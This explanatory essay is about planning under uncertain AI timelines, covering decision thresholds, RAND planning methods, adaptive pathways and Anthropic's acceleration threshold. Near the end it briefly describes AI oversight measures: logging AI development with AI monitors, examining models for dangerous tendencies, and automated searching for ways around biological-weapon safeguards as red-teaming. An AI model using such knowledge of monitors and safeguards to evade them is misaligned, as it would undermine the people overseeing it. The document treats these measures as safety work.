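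A forecaster can apply the correction partially. If past results took half as long as expected, a milestone forecast for ten years from now might arrive in five. If there is a 41% chance that this tendency will last, the forecaster could give 41% weight to the five-year date and 59% to the ten-year date, then revise those weights as new results arrive.

A planner who shortens a panel's latest timeline because its earlier forecasts were too slow may also count the same evidence twice, since the panel may have already adjusted. LEAP's time-horizon forecast suggests that its panel had not fully adjusted by May 2026, but that could change with each survey. Checking the panel's most recent short-term forecasts is safer than applying a fixed discount based on its record since 2022.

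AI may soon make such corrections easier to test. In September 2026 an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup, a general forecasting competition, for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth. As Hindustan Times explains, developers can give an AI forecaster only the information available on a past date, change its instructions and run the same question again, which is impossible with a person. Researchers could use this to check whether a rule such as "start from the recent trend" would have helped in 2023 or 2025. They would have to make sure the AI had not learned the answers in training, and a rule that worked for those years could still fail if the pace of progress changed again.

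## What a plan should change when the weights move

In the running example, an early test result raised the weight on fast progress from 20% to 51%. Whether that should change a plan depends on what the planner could do about it, and at what price. Suppose a measure costs C in every scenario and helps only in the fast one, where it averts a loss of L. It is worth buying if

P(fast) × L > C, which means P(fast) > C/L.

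A measure that costs 1 and averts a loss of 10 is worth buying when the chance of that loss is above 10%, so the planner should already have bought it at 20%. If the measure costs 4, the threshold is 40%. The rise from 20% to 51% therefore changes only the decision about the more expensive measure.

Thresholds also show which doubts about the evidence are worth settling. If there was an even chance that the test was uninformative, the weight rose only to 34%. The cheap measure is worth buying at either 34% or 51%, but the expensive one only at 51%. The planner should therefore find out whether the developer trained the AI on similar questions before spending 4 on the expensive measure.

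The formula is a simplification. If each measure worked only half the time, both thresholds would double, to 20% and 80%. If the expensive measure also averted a loss of 3 under continued progress, it would avert an expected loss of 3.5 with the original weights, nearly its cost. A government may also reasonably pay more than the expected loss to avoid a disaster, as people do when they insure their homes.

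### Lead time

Some measures take so long to build that the planner has to start while the weight is still uncertain. Suppose a measure takes 18 months to build, and in the fast scenario the loss comes in two years. The planner has six months to decide. If conclusive evidence will take a year to arrive, a planner who waits for it won't have the measure ready before the loss in that scenario.

In his Forethought essay, Ord warns governments against picking a comfortable AI timeline. He compares a minister who does this to a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as usual because experts also find it credible that it won't. He expects the uncertainty about timelines to last until events are upon us, when only blunt responses will be left.

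Buying a measure in stages often helps. Suppose the expensive measure costs 4, and the first 0.2 pays for design and recruitment, after which the planner can still cancel. Before the test, a weight of 20% was too low to justify the whole measure. But there was a 23.5% chance of an early pass, after which the planner could spend the other 3.8 to avert an expected loss of 5.1, a gain of 1.3. That chance was worth about 0.3 (23.5% of 1.3), more than the 0.2 the first stage cost, so the planner should have started the first stage before knowing the result.

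Stopping a measure has a different threshold from starting it. Once the planner has spent 3 of the 4, finishing costs only 1 and is worthwhile as long as the weight on fast progress stays above 10%. If that weight fell from 51% to 34%, the measure would still be worth finishing, even though it would no longer be worth starting.

News of faster progress can make a slow measure less valuable. In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues came to expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027. A measure that takes 18 months to build, started that December, would be ready in June 2028. If it has to be in place before that milestone, the news makes the danger more urgent and the measure less likely to help. The planner should then look for quicker measures, ways to build the original one faster, or ways to delay the milestone.

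### Assumption-based planning

These calculations need a list of possible measures and some idea of when each would help. Three planning methods can help draw up that list, and they use probabilities in different ways.

James Dewar and colleagues at RAND developed assumption-based planning for the US Army. Planners start from an existing plan and look for what could make it fail. One such plan might be for a government to protect the public by testing every leading AI before its release.

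1. Officials list the plan's assumptions. They might find that it relies on companies submitting their AIs on time, on tests that detect dangerous abilities, and on serious danger beginning only at release.
2. They pick out the assumptions that are both load-bearing and vulnerable. An assumption is load-bearing if the plan would need major changes without it, and vulnerable if it could plausibly fail during the plan's lifetime. The assumption about release is both, because companies use their best AIs internally first. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI improving itself) reports that METR saw scores for three internal Anthropic models that were better than any public one.
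3. They choose signposts that would show the assumption failing, such as a widening gap between internal and public models.
4. They take shaping actions, which make the assumption more likely to hold or the failure less harmful. Here the government could require a risk assessment before a company uses a new AI internally. Amodei has called for such a law, as Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*.
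5. They take hedging actions, which prepare for the failure. The government could train inspectors who are able to work inside the companies.

Dewar's method doesn't use probabilities. Officials only have to agree that an assumption could plausibly fail, so they can use the method while they are still arguing about timelines. But they can't use it to work out how much a hedge is worth. For example, if they can afford the inspectors or better tests but not both, they need at least a rough probability for each failure.

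### Robust decision making

Robert Lempert and colleagues, also at RAND, developed robust decision making for problems where experts can't agree on the probabilities, or even on how the system works. Their method starts with several plans and uses a computer to find the futures in which each one fails, whereas analysts usually make a prediction first and then choose the best plan for it.

Suppose a government wants to help workers who lose their jobs to AI. It could do nothing, start a large retraining programme now, or start a small one that it can expand. Officials and analysts first agree on the aims, the plans and the main uncertainties. The analysts then simulate each plan in hundreds or thousands of futures, with different speeds of AI progress, adoption and rehiring. The table reduces these to three futures, with invented costs in billions of pounds. The costs include the programme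 and the harm from unemployment.

| Plan | Slow | Continued | Fast | Greatest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No programme | 0 | 4 | 20 | 11 |
| Large programme now | 8 | 8 | 9 | 8 |
| Small programme that can expand | 2 | 3 | 12 | 3 |

A plan's regret is its cost minus the cost of the best plan for the same future. With no programme, the government would pay 20 under fast progress when it could have paid 9, a regret of 11. The small programme is the best plan only under continued progress, but its regret is never more than 3.

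The analysts next look for what the small programme's worst futures have in common. They might find that it fails whenever AI displaces workers faster than colleges can hire teachers, however capable the AI is. Officials can then improve the plan, for example by signing contracts with colleges in advance, and the analysts test it again.

Officials consider probabilities last, and ask how likely fast progress would have to be for a different plan to be better, rather than how likely it is. With these costs, the large programme has the lower expected cost only if the probability of fast progress is at least 63% to 67%, depending on how the remaining probability is divided between the other scenarios. The rise to 51% therefore doesn't change the choice. An official who puts the probability at 30% and one who puts it at 60% can both support the small programme.

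Which plan has the smallest worst-case regret depends on the plans and futures the analysts include. Choosing a plan this way can also give an extremely unlikely future as much influence as a probable one. Officials should check how likely the worst futures are before spending heavily to avoid them.

### Adaptive pathways

Marjolijn Haasnoot and colleagues developed dynamic adaptive policy pathways for water management in the Netherlands, where nobody knows how quickly the sea will rise. Planners using this method lay out a sequence of actions and decide in advance when to move from one to the next.

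A government that wants to oversee AI research inside companies could rely on written reports twice a year, place inspectors in the companies, or make companies wait before they use each new AI to build the next one. Officials first find each action's tipping point, the condition in which it no longer achieves its aim. For example, the reports might become inadequate once AI doubles the pace of progress, because each report then covers what used to be a year of change. The officials then map the possible routes, showing which actions can follow others and which rule others out. They choose an action to start with, a preferred route, and signposts to watch. Each signpost has a trigger, the value at which the government begins the next action.

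The trigger has to come before the tipping point by at least the lead time. Suppose it takes ten months to recruit inspectors and give them access, and the amount by which AI's speed-up exceeds 1 doubles every five months. The reports fail at a speed-up of 2. Ten months earlier, or two doublings, the speed-up is 1.25, so that is the trigger. If the government waits until the speed-up reaches 2, it will be 5 by the time the inspectors start work.

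A law imposing waiting periods might take 18 months. If it were needed at the same tipping point, its trigger would be a speed-up of only 1.08, which is too small to measure reliably, so the government couldn't wait for a signal. It could draft the law now and train the officials who would enforce it, to shorten the time between the trigger and the result.

Changing the scenario weights changes when the government expects to reach the tipping points, but not the tipping points themselves. If the weight on fast progress rises, officials can bring those dates forward without redrawing the map, and spend more on keeping later actions available. The method works best when conditions change slowly compared with the time needed to respond, which is a safer assumption for sea levels than for AI.

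The AI Futures Project's own policy proposal has a similar structure. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues for pausing AI research and development as soon as possible, then negotiating an international slowdown. If the talks fail and China seems determined to race, development would resume only as fast as needed to avoid losing to China. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, though he wants development to slow enough to be safe.

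### Preparing for early or late arrival

Governments, charities and researchers also have to divide their effort between preparing for advanced AI that arrives soon and for advanced AI that arrives much later. Ord favours a mix of both. He thinks the world at large does too little to prepare for an early arrival, while people who already work on AI risks may be betting on an early arrival rather than just hedging against it.

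One of his reasons is that if transformative AI arrived late, it would arrive in a different world. If it came in 2028, the American president and the leading companies would probably be the same as in early 2026, when he wrote. By 2035, a financial crash could have removed those companies, China could have built its own chip industry or invaded Taiwan, and high unemployment could have changed what voters want from regulation. Plans that depend on today's officials and companies would then be of little use.

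Ord's other reason is that some of the most valuable work takes years to produce results. In 2009 he and the philosopher Will MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge part of their income to charity. After 17 years more than 10,000 people had joined, and he thinks their pledges achieved thousands of times as much as his own donations would have. Starting a research field, writing a book and training students also take a long time to have an effect.

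He estimates that a book needs about five years to have an impact, and he gives transformative AI a one-in-five chance of arriving within that time. The risk of being too late therefore reduces a book project's expected value by only about 20%. He guesses that someone whose best option takes five to ten years to produce results should still choose it about half the time.

Ord accepts that AI safety and governance are more neglected now than they will be later, which is a reason to concentrate on early arrival. If AI arrives in 2035, many more people will have worked on the problem by then, so one more person today makes less difference. If it arrives in 2027, there will be little preparation beyond what exists today. Ord agrees that this difference in neglect can matter more than the risk of finishing too late. But money that arrives in 2034 can't buy a research field with ten years' experience,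 so some preparation for late arrival also has to start now.

How much effort a plan should put into early arrival depends partly on what everyone else is doing. Suppose the chance of early arrival is 51%, the stakes are the same either way, and each doubling of total effort on either case adds the same benefit if that case occurs. The best division of total effort is then 51% for early arrival and 49% for late. If others already put 70% into early arrival, the next donation should go to late arrival. But if preparing for early arrival does twice as much good as preparing for late arrival, the ideal share for early arrival rises to about 68%, close to the existing 70%, so two funders with the same timelines could disagree about where to give.

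Evidence from late 2026 strengthens the case for early arrival. After METR's study of Anthropic, the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three, according to 80,000 Hours. Lifland and colleagues' November forecast gave roughly even odds of expert-level AI (TED-AI) before 2028. If a five-year project became worthless once such AI arrived, it would keep at most about half its expected value, compared with 80% in Ord's calculation.

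Ord disputes the strength of this evidence. He thinks the test scores show progress only about 1.4 times as fast as before, not twice as fast, after allowing for a one-off jump from the larger training run behind Mythos. Shlegeris replies that the scores are only the part of METR's evidence that Anthropic didn't redact, and weren't the main reason for METR's conclusion. The economist Karthik Tadepalli examined public data expecting to cast doubt on METR's result, but ended up convinced by it. Naam's figures from inside OpenAI and Google are a reason to keep some weight on a slower path, at least for messy real work.

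The new evidence should shift effort towards preparing for early arrival, but it doesn't justify abandoning every slow project. If a slow project's value is discounted by 50%, it has to be at least twice as good as the best quick one, and Ord notes that people's best options are often several times better than their second best. Lifland thinks that making the risk from superintelligence very small would take many years of slowdown. If governments agreed to a slowdown, new research fields and well-trained students would have the time they need, so even someone who expects superintelligence in 2027 without one has a reason to support some slow projects.

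### Anthropic's trigger for acceleration

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, sets a threshold for the point at which AI greatly speeds up AI research. Under the version in force since July 2026, the threshold is met if either Anthropic's AI becomes able to replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, defined as within a factor of five, or there is "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress.

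For the second of these, Anthropic has to "observe or expect" a doubling in the rate at which AI abilities improve. It measures the doubling against both the rate it would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. Automation must also plausibly account for much of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to produce even greater acceleration. If effective compute normally grows ninefold in a year, doubling the rate means fitting two years of growth into one, for an 81-fold increase.

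Anthropic revised this threshold in April and again in July. The July revision excluded cases where AI only offsets a slowdown from other causes and progress stays steady. That is reasonable for a threshold meant to detect runaway improvement, and Anthropic acknowledges that the idea has been hard to turn into a test. But a company that sets its own threshold and judges whether it has been met can also change it when it becomes inconvenient.

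Meeting the threshold does not oblige Anthropic to stop. The company plans to do ambitious security research, log all critical AI development and have AI search the logs for threats, and systematically examine its models for dangerous tendencies. It also plans to become better than its paid outside testers at finding ways around its safeguards, and to publish externally reviewed risk reports. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes the company's commitment at this threshold as pursuing the relevant goals on its safety roadmap. Anthropic calls these public goals rather than hard commitments. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, on thezvi, Mowshowitz called the whole policy "a plan of action, not a set of commitments".

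Anthropic recommends much stricter standards for the whole industry. For example, a developer should make a strong argument that even the most capable states could not steal its models and use them to cause a catastrophe. The company won't promise to meet these standards alone, because it thinks that if careful developers paused, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. It promises to delay development in two situations. If it has a clear lead, it will delay until it can show that the risk is contained, or until it loses the lead. If all its closest competitors can already show that they have contained the risk, it will delay until it matches them. Neither promise covers a close race against a competitor with weak safety measures, which is when a delay would hurt the company most.

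In August 2026 Anthropic reported that progress had accelerated by less than a factor of two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic had crossed that threshold by 15 July, though it agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models at that time were low. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private version of Anthropic's report. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations still leaned towards thinking that Anthropic had not crossed the threshold by 15 July. On 6 November, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) concluded from METR's newer study that it had.

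Anthropic agreed four days later, in a filing for its stock market listing. It based the decision on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress, not on what current models had done. The day before the filing, it had said that its newest release, Mythos 5.2, did not appear to meet the threshold. Zinner explains that both statements can be true because the earlier one was only about Mythos 5.2, while the filing was about where the company's research is heading.

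Allowing expectations to count was a good choice because it gives the company some lead time. By the time test scores show faster progress, the research behind them is already over. Anthropic admitted to investors in early November that it had previously failed to notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. But outsiders can't check an expectation. The company didn't say which future models it had in mind or how much acceleration it expected, and it had redacted its forecasts for future models from METR's study.

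Anthropic said in the filing that it was still "evaluating the implications" of meeting the threshold. On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company was also moving more than 100 employees to safety work, in addition to dozens it had already moved. It had set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. As an experiment, it would wait 14 days before using each new leading model in research meant to make later ones more capable. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

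The threshold probably did not cause the delay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that Anthropic told investors on 26 October, two weeks before it decided that it had met the threshold, that it was delaying a training run by more than a month. The blog adds that nobody outside the company saw the original date or can verify the new one. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) also records that on 6 October the company finished one of the planned measures, an automated system for finding ways around its safeguards against biological weapons, nearly three months ahead of schedule.

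The threshold still gave Anthropic a reason to measure its own acceleration and gave outsiders a definite claim to test. But by Haasnoot's standard it is incomplete, because a trigger should start an action the planner has already chosen. Anthropic was still working out its response after announcing that it had met the threshold, and so used up some of the lead time it had gained by acting on expectations.

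### How often to review a plan

A planner who reconsiders everything after each announcement will have little time left to carry out the plan. Anthropic's first policy on safety evaluations created a similar problem. It required a comprehensive assessment every three months, which led staff to prioritize frequent testing over more thorough tests and better methods. In 2024 the company began requiring an assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months of improvements made after the main training, whichever came first.

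It makes sense to limit the gap between reviews both to six months and to a fourfold increase in effective compute, because the amount of progress in six months can change. If effective compute grows ninefold a year, it quadruples in about seven and a half months, so the review happens at six months. If it grows 81-fold a year, it quadruples in less than four months, and the review happens then, without anyone having to notice that progress has sped up.

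Anthropic's current policy calls for a risk report every three to six months, and separate analyses when something important happens between reports. Anthropic has 30 days to publish a separate analysis after it determines that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed. Forecasters have also departed from their schedules. Lifland and colleagues published their November forecast less than three months after the previous one, mainly because of METR's report, and warned that their haste might have left errors in the modelling.

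A planner can use decision thresholds to judge which news justifies an early review. Before the test result, the planner gave fast progress 20%, or odds of 1 to 4. The expensive measure has a threshold of 40%, or odds of 2 to 3, so news must be about 2.7 times as likely under fast progress as under the other scenarios combined to reach it. That ratio was 4.2 for the early pass, which justified an immediate review, but a new benchmark record with a ratio of 1.01 does not. The planner should still write down smaller items, because two independent ones with a ratio of 1.7 each would together be enough.

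Evidence against the fast scenario needs the same treatment. The cheap measure would stop being worthwhile only if that scenario's weight fell below 10%, which would take news less than half as likely under fast progress as under the other scenarios. Between reviews, the planner can ignore weaker evidence in either direction. Ord recommends spending less time on daily AI news anyway, because if transformative AI arrives in the 2030s, it will hardly matter which company was ahead this month.
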